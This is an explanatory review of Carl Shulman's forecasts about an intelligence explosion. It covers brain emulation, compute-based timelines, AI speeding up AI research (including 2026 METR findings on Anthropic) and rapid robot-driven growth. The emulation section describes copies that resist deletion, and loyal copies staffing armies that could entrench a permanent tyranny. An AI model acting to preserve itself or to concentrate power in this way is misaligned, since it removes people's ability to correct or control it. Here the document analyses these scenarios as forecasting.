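# Carl Shulman's forecasts of an intelligence explosion and AI-driven transformation, 2008–2024

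## When did Shulman expect human-level AI, and by what route?

Carl Shulman is a researcher who has written since the late 2000s about what would follow if computers could do the work of human minds. According to Fabiano and ignoranceprior's short Alignment Forum biography, *Carl Shulman*, he studied philosophy at Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at a hedge fund and a law firm. He then became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* also lists him as directing careers research at the charity 80,000 Hours in early 2012. He wrote guest posts for a 2008 debate on AI between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which MIRI (2013) published as a book. By 2023 he was a research associate at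 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in his interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that many earlier guests had traced a lot of their biggest ideas to Shulman.

Shulman's work centres on the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the work of improving AI, so that each improvement comes faster than the last. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described the hypothesis that programs able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, would greatly speed up technology by designing their successors. Engineers might write or train such programs directly, or create them through whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. His later forecasts depend on effective compute,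 which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upward for software that achieves more with the same machines. If a developer doubles its computers and also halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold.

### Copied minds

Around 2010 Shulman treated whole brain emulation as a serious candidate for the first human-level software. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he took his date from a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates suggested that emulation might be feasible by mid-century. His own argument was that, once emulations existed, superorganisms would come to dominate. These are groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

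Human workers are at their best for only part of the day. The owner of an emulation could save its state at its peak, start a fresh copy from it whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The owner could also experiment with education by training a million copies in different ways, building the next generation from the best and deleting the rest to reuse their hardware. An emulation that cares about its own survival would resist this, unless it regards its copies as itself or puts some cause above its life. As evidence that some people already hold such views, Shulman pointed to a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

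Competition then determines which emulations survive. As long as an emulation earns more than the rent on its hardware, somebody profits by making another copy, so copying continues until wages only just cover that rent. A lineage that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford to run.

A government could forbid the practice, but economies of emulations might double in perhaps weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms might soon outgrow one that did not. A country with superorganisms might also fight differently. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other but only by suffering a retaliation that would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose hardware and could run fresh copies on replacements.

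So he forecast that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some form of global governance restrained selection. He argued that copies with identical, stable loyalties could staff an entire army or police force, which would make a permanent tyranny easier. But they could also make it easier to enforce treaties and escape ruinous competition, by staffing joint inspection teams that rival states trust. He advised selecting and testing the earliest emulations with great care.

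Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the forecast can't yet be tested. The step from advantage to dominance looks weakest, because it requires nearly perfect competition, which a handful of owners or early regulation could prevent. Part of what the forecast describes already happens with language models. Companies that serve them routinely start each job from the same saved state and discard the working copy afterwards, a practice that arose without competition between lineages.

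Shulman's forecasts no longer rely on reverse-engineering the brain. He told Patel that in the 2000s he had thought of it as a backstop, in case the algorithms proved absurdly difficult to find in other ways. "It's not as though neuroscience is driving AI progress," he said. He said researchers had built things that worked and sometimes noticed afterwards that they resembled the brain.

### If software comes last

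Leaving emulation aside, the date depends on whether hardware or software is the limiting factor. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg discussed an argument they attributed to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, that hardware will cheaply provide more than a brain's worth of processing within several decades, that the software will probably follow within another two, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. That date comes from the earlier writers, though Fabiano and ignoranceprior credit it to Shulman and Sandberg, who were mainly concerned with what happens if good hardware does not lead to good software.

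Sandberg explained the reasoning the day after their talk, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010):

1. An AI's effective intelligence grows with its hardware, because more hardware means more copies, faster copies or larger ones.
2. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI appears on roughly the biggest machine that researchers can afford. Little remains for extra copies, and growth from then on keeps pace with the supply of chips.
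3. If software is the last obstacle, computers go on getting cheaper while researchers hunt for the missing ideas.
4. When the ideas arrive, the world already owns far more computing power than one AI needs. This stock is the hardware overhang, and it allows very many AI workers from the first day.

The longer the software is delayed, the bigger the jump when it arrives. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years and the software comes twenty years late, the money that would have run one AI at the start of the delay will run about a thousand at the end. Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth transition is hard to defend. He and Shulman had some evidence that software was the obstacle, because hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Salamon (2011), a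 colleague at the Singularity Institute, made the same case and reported that most AI researchers of the time also suspected that software was the obstacle.

Later events look more like the second step than the fourth. Shulman told Patel that spending on hardware for large training runs was the thing that was "really off-trend". He cited figures from the research group Epoch showing that budgets were doubling about every six months and hardware efficiency about every two years, and he described companies waiting for deliveries of the newest chips so that they could start larger runs. There was no large stock of suitable machines sitting idle until somebody had the right idea. Under the 2010 reasoning, this suggests a softer start.

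But the reasoning assumes that the machine that produces the first AI can barely run it, which is wrong by a wide margin with modern methods. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per word as running the finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days. The same computers could then, ideally, produce 45 trillion words in the next 100 days, or about five million a second. If one copy writes ten words a second, that is half a million copies. Real systems fall short of this ideal, but the order of magnitude is enough to show that a developer who has spent everything on training still has an overhang the day training ends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the related point that AI can apply the better software it finds to existing hardware at once, without waiting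 for factories.

### What evolution can prove

All of this assumes that engineers can develop the necessary software. The traditional argument is that evolution produced human minds without planning, so engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) examines how much of that argument is sound.

Shulman and Bostrom first estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution on computers. Earth has about 10^19 insects. Giving each a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, and adding a factor of ten for all other animals, makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes anything from a few operations per second to about 10^10, depending on the detail, and simulating a billion years in one year multiplies the requirement by 10^9. They put the total at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although their stated inputs seem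 to give nearer 10^34 at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10^16. Computers were gaining one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) every 6.7 years, so even a century of such progress would not close the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as developing immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether that would reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or 25, so evolution gives a real but very loose upper bound on the difficulty of creating human-level AI.

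There is also a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, every species that asked the question would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. Human existence alone therefore doesn't seem to show whether it is easy or nearly impossible for intelligence to evolve.

Whether it really is unable depends on a dispute in anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand are. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random observer from some reference class. All observers are in those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads becomes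 a hundred times likelier than tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier before you learn your room number, and learning it cancels that advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

Even before considering fossil evidence, the second rule favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily over the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis by a factor of 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom noted that some would object to a rule this strong, because it turns any positive prior probability that the world contains infinitely many observers like us into a certainty.

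Without it, the evidence has to come from things that observers were not bound to see. Any human observer would find that human ancestors had taken every step human minds require, but might not have found intelligent octopuses. Octopuses independently evolved memory, visual communication and tool use after their last common ancestor with people, a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants are further examples. The path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable animal brain is therefore probably not extremely hard. This argument leaves open two possibilities, which Shulman also listed in a set of lecture slides. The shared ancestor may by luck have had a brain design that could be extended, or the hard part may be getting from a crow's intelligence to a person's.

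The timing of evolution narrows the second gap. A step is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as t^n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, with about 1.1 billion left. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that ever completed them would have done so this early, so a much larger number of hard steps is implausible. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

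By 2023 Shulman thought the selection effect "not that important an issue". He filled the remaining gap with work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the neurons of different species and describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. People have brains more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood in which to train them, much as a developer might build a bigger model and train it for longer. Most animals die too young to benefit from this. If half of a species dies every three months, about one in a thousand survives a childhood of thirty months. This is a good explanation of why high intelligence is rare in nature, and it fits what researchers have seen when they enlarge neural networks, but it doesn't establish how much computation an artificial version needs.

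### From orders of magnitude to dates

Shulman deliberately started by assuming little about how much computation human-level AI would need. As he reconstructed his reasoning for Patel, as much computation as a fruit fly living for one minute is surely too little, and a rerun of evolution with some simple shortcuts is surely enough. He had little reason to favor any amount in between, so he spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude, with some on 10^25 operations, some on 10^30 and some on 10^35. In 2005 he saw nothing to suggest that human-level AI was imminent, so he would have lowered the probability of its arriving in the next five or ten years.

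With such a spread, the chance of success in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude of computation researchers cross that year. For most of the field's history they crossed few, because budgets stayed similar and only the chips improved. Since about 2010, according to the Epoch data he cited, the computation used in training has grown about four times as fast.

By Shulman's 2023 figures, hardware efficiency doubled in about two years, budgets in six months and software efficiency in a year or less. Together these give 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 doublings of effective compute a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude. If ten orders of magnitude lay ahead, five years at that pace would cover half of them, and so half of the probability assigned to them. Shulman was more cautious, saying that the scale-up would cover something like half of the remaining distance in about ten years.

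AI spending that starts at $100 billion and doubles every six months would reach $100 trillion in five years, which was Shulman's figure for the entire world economy, so its growth must slow towards that of the economy well before then. The supply of physicists and other scientists willing to switch to AI also runs down. Without budget growth, 3.5 doublings a year become 1.5, or fewer if software research slows. Shulman concentrated his probability on the ten years after 2023 because this surge can happen only once. If it does not produce advanced AI, the chance per year drops and the wait may be long.

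The conclusion depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If twenty orders of magnitude remain instead of ten, the same five years get only a quarter of the probability. The 2012 paper shows how uncertain that upper end is. Its lowest figure, run for a year, comes to more than 10^38 operations in total, and reducing that to 10^35 requires a judgement about how inefficient evolution was. The method also bases the date on computation, whereas his work with Sandberg had emphasized missing ideas.

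In 2023, Shulman recalled that in the 2000s he had expected human-level AI by "the middle of the century-ish". His comments from nearer the time give a later date. In January 2013, in a comment on ahartell's LessWrong post *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013), he put his median "near the end of the century", assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress first. Yudkowsky was surprised, and reported that he had asked Shulman in person for an exact figure and that Shulman had averaged his last several estimates to get 2083.

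Shulman's reasons then were mostly that progress was slow or likely to slow. Chip features were approaching the size of atoms, so hardware progress would probably slow dramatically. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation were not coming much faster than before, and the trends suggested that human performance on many tasks was decades away. Emulation needed powerful hardware and far better models of the brain, and he cited a simulation by Sandberg whose estimates for its arrival centred around 2075. He called his own estimate neither stable nor solid.

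He may have held the mid-century view first and then moved to a later date. His 2010 paper mentions mid-century, but that date comes from the roadmap and applies only to emulation. The 2013 comments are better evidence than his later recollection, and they show a larger change of mind than the interview suggested. In ten years he went from a median about seventy years away to a forecast concentrated on the next ten. The trends he had relied on failed early. The systems he discussed with Patel included AlphaZero, a program that had reached superhuman play by generating its own games. The ten-year window runs to 2033, so the forecast cannot be scored yet.

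### The price of a training run

In 2023 Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at $50 million to $100 million, and asked Shulman whether anyone could pay for something thousands of times larger. Shulman said a billion-dollar run was "absolutely going to happen", because the large technology companies had research budgets of tens of billions of dollars and thought one percentage point of the search market was worth a billion. He thought a $100 billion run was also feasible, provided each larger model kept opening up new uses.

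He based the higher figure on the supply of chips. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had revenue of about $25 billion, and TSMC, which manufactures them, had more than $50 billion. In 2021 Nvidia had accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue, and most of that was not for AI. Redirecting existing factories could therefore raise output of AI chips more than tenfold, enough for a $10 billion training run, and better chips would help reach $100 billion. A trillion-dollar run would need new factories. He argued that the potential return could justify even that, because the world pays $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year in wages.

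Shulman set no date for either sum, but his first claim held up quickly. By mid-2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was saying in public that models costing about $1 billion were already in training. The second claim is harder to settle. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they planned to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years through a project called Stargate, so money on the necessary scale is clearly available. But a data centre lasts for years and spends much of its time serving customers and running experiments, so its price is not the price of a training run. No developer is known to have put $100 billion into a single run as of December 2026. The building plans support Shulman's claim that such a run could be done, but nobody has yet shown that it is worth doing.

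## How did he expect AI to speed up AI research, and has it?

In November 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly machine intelligence would change the world. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself quickly and leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected improvements to spread so that the whole economy sped up together. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman (2008) argued that brain emulation, the technology Hanson favoured, could lead to an outcome much closer to the one Yudkowsky expected.

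The argument begins when a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage. From then on the project needs computers more than it needs experts. Shulman defined three quantities: s, the researcher-years that anyone has spent so far on improving the emulation software; h, the project's hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. If emulations do all the research, then

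ds/dt = h · e(s)

Better software lets the same machines run more researchers, so e rises with s. Shulman did not say how steeply. A simple illustration is e = s^r, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of s takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the sequence depends on r:

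- With r = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 2, they take 12, 6 and 3 months. Infinitely many would fit into 24 months, so real software must reach some limit first.

Shulman wrote that steady growth requires e to match h very precisely, and that ten times the hardware would bring "an immediate explosion". One reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether somebody could explain this with equations. The claim about hardware fails in the equation above. Ten times the hardware makes every doubling take a tenth as long, which would feel explosive, but if each doubling was already taking longer than the last, that would continue.

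The claim is stronger when the equation includes human researchers: ds/dt = H + h · e(s), where H is the number of humans. Suppose a project has 1,000 people and 100 emulations, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 30% more work than the last. A doubling adds 100 emulations and raises the workforce by 9%, so the next one takes about 19% longer. With ten times the hardware, the project would have 1,000 emulations, so a doubling would raise the workforce by half and the next one would take 13% less time. The smaller project would reach that point too if its people kept working, so hardware determines when AI labour outweighs human labour. Shulman expected a larger increase than tenfold, because he thought a government would take over the project and give it much of the nation's server capacity, enough for many millions of copies.

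Hanson replied that this was a "basic economic confusion". A firm that makes emulations cheaply grows rich, he argued, but wealth doesn't make it better at inventing the next generation, and anyone else with money can invest in the same research. The leader doesn't get its own emulations at cost either, because it gives up the rent it could have earned on each copy it assigns to research. Shulman answered that at first only the leader would know how to build a cost-effective emulation, so its research money would achieve vastly more than a rival's. If it sold the technology, it would lose that monopoly because it could not protect its designs.

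The two sides held fairly similar views on how fast the world might change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the question to a nuclear reactor, whose behavior depends on whether each neutron produces slightly less than one more, slightly more than one, or a great many. He tentatively placed Hanson at slightly more than one, and noted that Hanson had forecast a world economy that doubles every one to twelve months. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the gains. AI companies today do some of what each man described. They sell access to their models, and their own researchers also use newer ones that outsiders cannot buy.

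### What a doubling costs

By 2023 Shulman's argument was about trained AI systems rather than emulations, and it relied on data about past research. He told Patel that people underrate the input-output curve, which describes how much extra effort each further improvement takes. His main example came from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and he had done an early version of the same analysis at MIRI about ten years before, mostly with data from Intel and other chip makers. Over the period the paper covers, computing per dollar rose a millionfold, or 20 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Computing per dollar therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of research effort.

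Shulman argued that better chips would increase the number of AI researchers, though they don't increase the number of human ones. If a millionfold increase in computing could run a million times as many AI workers, it would easily supply the 18-fold rise in labour that some people take as a sign that progress will run out. He thought the ratio of computing growth to labour growth had probably dropped somewhat as chips approached physical limits.

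He suggested that software efficiency was doubling every eight months and that each doubling might need 25% to 35% more effort than the one before. If the increase is 30% and the AI workforce doubles each time because each copy needs half the computing power, the second doubling takes 8 × 1.3 ÷ 2 = 5.2 months and the third 3.4. The whole series adds up to about 23 months. In the 2008 notation, r is about 2.6.

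This calculation assumes that AI does all the research labour from the start and that nothing else slows the research. While people still do most of the work, a doubling of software hardly enlarges the workforce, as in the emulation example. Shulman also expected progress to slow again once the software approached the best that existing hardware allows. The 30% is also less certain than the figure for chips. He qualified it with "maybe", and the study he cited as evidence on software, by Tamay Besiroglu, relied on proxies for research effort such as counts of papers and employees.

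### Well short of human level

Shulman expected the intelligence explosion to start before AI equals people at everything, at the point where it raises researchers' effective productivity by 50% to 100%. A field with 10,000 people would then get the results it would have had with 15,000 or 20,000. A 100% boost would shorten the software doubling time from eight months to four, and the better AI that results would give a larger boost the next time. He said that an AI with no weaknesses compared with people, plus the usual advantages of software, would be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion".

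A weaker system could still speed up AI research through the quantity of work it does. A developer can have a model answer a question many times and take a majority vote, or search through far more options than a person would. It can also have the model write a billion programming exercises, which no company would employ people to do, and train on the ones that a computer can check automatically.

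Patel objected that a few exceptional researchers might account for most of the progress, in which case automating everyone else's routine work would change little. Shulman granted that there was "a lot of truth" in this. He said that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gains come only once AI can do the whole job. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's post modelling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers argued that if half of the work is not coding and strictly limits the rest, no speed-up in coding can more than double output. By that reasoning, perfect coding tools could at most reach the top of Shulman's range.

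He expected software to improve before chips and robots because better software gets more out of the machines a developer already owns, while a better chip design takes months to reach production. AI would work on hardware too, but the early gains would be largest in software.

### Davidson's simulation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned ideas of this kind into a model of the whole economy. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The main inputs are:

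- the computing power needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, for which his median was 10^36 operations using 2020 methods;
- the gap between that system and one that can do 20% of tasks, for which he guessed a factor of 10,000 in effective compute and thought anything from 10 to 100 million plausible;
- the growth of spending on chips, research and training;
- the returns to research, which he estimated at about 5 doublings of hardware efficiency and 1.25 of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending;
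- the extent to which tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.

At each step the simulation calculates the size of the largest training run, converts it into the share of tasks AI can do, adds the AI labour to research and production, and calculates how much better the next run will be. With Davidson's best guesses, the transition takes about 5 years, compared with 12 if AI doesn't help. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The median transition took about 3 years, and the middle 80% took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. He expected it to take less than a year to go from full automation to superintelligence.

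The model also gives a rough estimate of how much automation Shulman's threshold requires. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3, depending on how many AI workers the developer can assign to them. To double output, AI would need to take over roughly a fifth to a half of the tasks.

Davidson thanked Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas", and Shulman told Patel that the report "spun out of" his earlier work and that he had advised on it. Their agreement that self-improvement would be fast is therefore not independent confirmation, since both rely largely on the same line of reasoning, which the report develops in more detail.

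Davidson is more cautious than Shulman where they differ. He assumed that software for training advanced AI doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, not every eight months. His median date for full automation was 2043, well beyond the ten years in which Shulman had concentrated his probability. They differ most on the returns to software research. Davidson's figure of 1.25 means that each doubling needs about 74% more effort, while Shulman had suggested about 30%.

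### Experiments that cost money

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the machines that once served a thousand people might spend most of their time waiting. Patel raised a version of this problem with Shulman, giving the example of a trial run that costs $10 million. Shulman agreed that such experiments would be expensive and said researchers would rely more on small networks and short problems, hoping the lessons carry over. Davidson's model includes computing power as a separate input to software research for this reason.

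How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made the simple assumption that the two matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. Doubling the workforce while computing stays fixed then raises output by 41%. The table applies this to both estimates of the returns, starting from Shulman's eight months.

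| Effort needed for each further doubling | Successive doublings if only labour matters | Successive doublings if labour and computing matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more (Shulman) | 8, 5.2, 3.4 months | 8, 7.4, 6.8 months |
| 74% more (Davidson) | 8, 7.0, 6.1 months | 8, 9.8, 12.1 months |

The acceleration becomes very gradual with Shulman's figure and disappears with Davidson's. On the equal-importance assumption, r has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up without more computers, and the evidence doesn't establish that it does. Forethought's 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, concluded that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns, which requires only that r exceed 1 when labour is the sole input. Some of Epoch AI's estimates of r for other kinds of software are above 1, and others, including one for a chess engine, are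 below it.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a test that once needed a thousand chips now needs five hundred, the same machines can run twice as many tests, and the middle column of the table applies again. But this works only if small experiments remain informative. When the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at data from four AI companies in 2025, their result depended on this condition. In their basic model, labour substituted easily for computing. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, the two became complements, and extra labour achieved little without extra machines.

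AI might also choose experiments better than people do. If labour and computing matter equally, an AI that could learn as much from experiments using half the computing would raise research output by 41%, the same as doubling the workforce.

### The 2026 evidence

The most striking recent change is a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

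Shulman's software doubling time measures the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed result, but loss also falls when a developer pays for a larger training run. This may explain much of the drop here. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power may have taken effect at once. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) noted that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation for the gap is that models differ in how well they use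 longer outputs. The loss figures are therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to Shulman's question. A small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls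 to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR measured progress on an index of overall capability, which rises with both computing power and better software. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to separate the two contributions. If better software alone doubled the overall pace, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. On Shulman's 2023 baseline, that would cut the doubling time from eight months to about three or four. If labour and computing matter equally, researchers would need a four- to ninefold boost, and more like tenfold by now because they have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff report a boost of about twelvefold, but this is weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that such surveys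 suffer from small samples and poor calibration.

But Shulman's threshold was only 1.5 to 2 times. On Cotra's assumptions, even the 1.4-fold estimate implies that researchers' productivity has about doubled, if AI is responsible. So AI has probably passed his threshold at Anthropic while still weaker than people at some parts of research, as he expected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

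The proviso that AI is responsible may not hold. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited AI assistants then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show a single speed-up of about the same size in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted the same training method later. METR itself thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It credits AI with most of the current effect, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot check them.

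A single doubling of the pace fits either explanation. A new training method would leave Anthropic improving at a higher but constant pace, which is how nostalgebraist reads the public data so far, whereas Shulman's feedback loop would make the pace rise again. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent another rise over the next year, and Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

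## How fast did he expect robots, output and military power to grow?

Shulman expected the physical economy to change soon after software did. He told Patel that many people can picture AI becoming very clever on servers, but not how that would change industry or armies.

### Human hands first

Shulman thought hands would be the scarcest resource at the start. Manufacturers were making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and mechanical hands were expensive, partly because the software to control them didn't exist, so nobody made them in bulk. But people have billions of hands, and even factory workers spend much of their paid time looking and deciding. Shulman guessed that physical motions make up about 10% of work. An AI could coach an untrained person through a skilled job over a smartphone and headset, and people who had lost office jobs to AI could do manual work too.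 He thought raising workers everywhere to rich-country productivity might multiply output five- or tenfold. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reaches a similar total by multiplying three guesses: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from more people doing manual work.

The next step in Shulman's scenario is to convert car factories to make robots. The industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and he calculated that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. At about 1.5 tonnes a car, each robot would weigh 90 kilograms, so the arithmetic holds. His precedent was the conversion of American factories in the Second World War, which took several years without AI.

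Measuring by mass gives a generous estimate, though. The car industry earns roughly $22 per kilogram of car, based on Shulman's figure of $2 trillion in annual revenue. At that price, a 90-kilogram robot would cost $2,000, while the better industrial robots of the time cost about $50,000. Shulman acknowledged that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but the gap is wide enough that precision parts could run short long before steel does. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore looks at the supply of components and the time it takes to build factories.

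After that, robots build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need. The speed of growth then depends on how long the whole system of machines takes to double. Shulman expected the first doublings to take less than a year and later ones months.

### What a copy costs

He started with how much a machine could earn. In 2024 he went through the figures again with host Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. An H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, cost about $30,000 and by his estimate performed about as many operations per second as a human brain. If software let it do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days.

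That price assumes the chip factory will run for years. For the economy to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in about a year. Suppose a $1 billion factory makes 10,000 robots a year for ten years. Its cost adds $10,000 to each robot if spread over the ten years, but $100,000 if the first year's robots must cover all of it. Shulman thought this could raise capital costs about tenfold. The increase looks smaller for chips. TSMC, the largest manufacturer, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion in plant and equipment, so charging all the equipment to a single year would multiply prices by roughly two and a half. Even a tenfold rise would leave a payback time of about four months.

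Robots have less room for a cost increase. A $50,000 robot that works around the clock might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year. If its cost rose to $500,000, it would take about two years to pay for itself. Shulman answered that mass production, better designs and the disappearance of human salaries would cut the underlying cost at least tenfold, to perhaps $5,000, which would offset the increase. His forecast of a doubling time under a year therefore depends on this saving, which he estimated only roughly.

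Wages are also a problematic measure because if millions of chips offered skilled work, its price would fall and a chip would no longer earn $100 an hour. Shulman knew this, and told Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge. He cared about how long machines take to produce their own equivalent, and used the wage figures as a first estimate of that.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that cites Shulman's forecast, addresses that question without using wages. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast the existing stock of equipment could reproduce itself if labour were free. With current production methods, this would take about one year. A later part of the series allows cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the fastest production methods from any period since 1947, and gets four to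 eight months. These are maximum rates, and an economy that also consumes some of its output would grow more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect the first fully automated doublings to take about a year. Shulman's "under a year" is therefore plausible if AI can do all the work, but a doubling time of one or two months would require technology that nobody has yet built.

### Sunlight and duckweed

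Shulman also considered whether energy would limit the machines' growth. The best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in less than a year, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts do so in about two-thirds of a year. Rapid expansion lengthens the payback time, because the first year's output must also cover the energy used to build the panel factory. But Shulman noted that the price of panels had fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and argued that another tenfold improvement would bring the doubling time for energy to about one month. However, price includes wages and profit, so the energy needed to make a panel may not be able to fall as far.

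He cited living things as evidence that much faster copying is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours on sunlight, duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies, which have brains, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an economy that makes computer chips is extremely complicated. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to limited food and the time needed for learning. Farm chickens with unlimited feed outgrow wild adults in six weeks. A human child needs years to train its brain, whereas a new computer can receive a copy of a trained AI at once.

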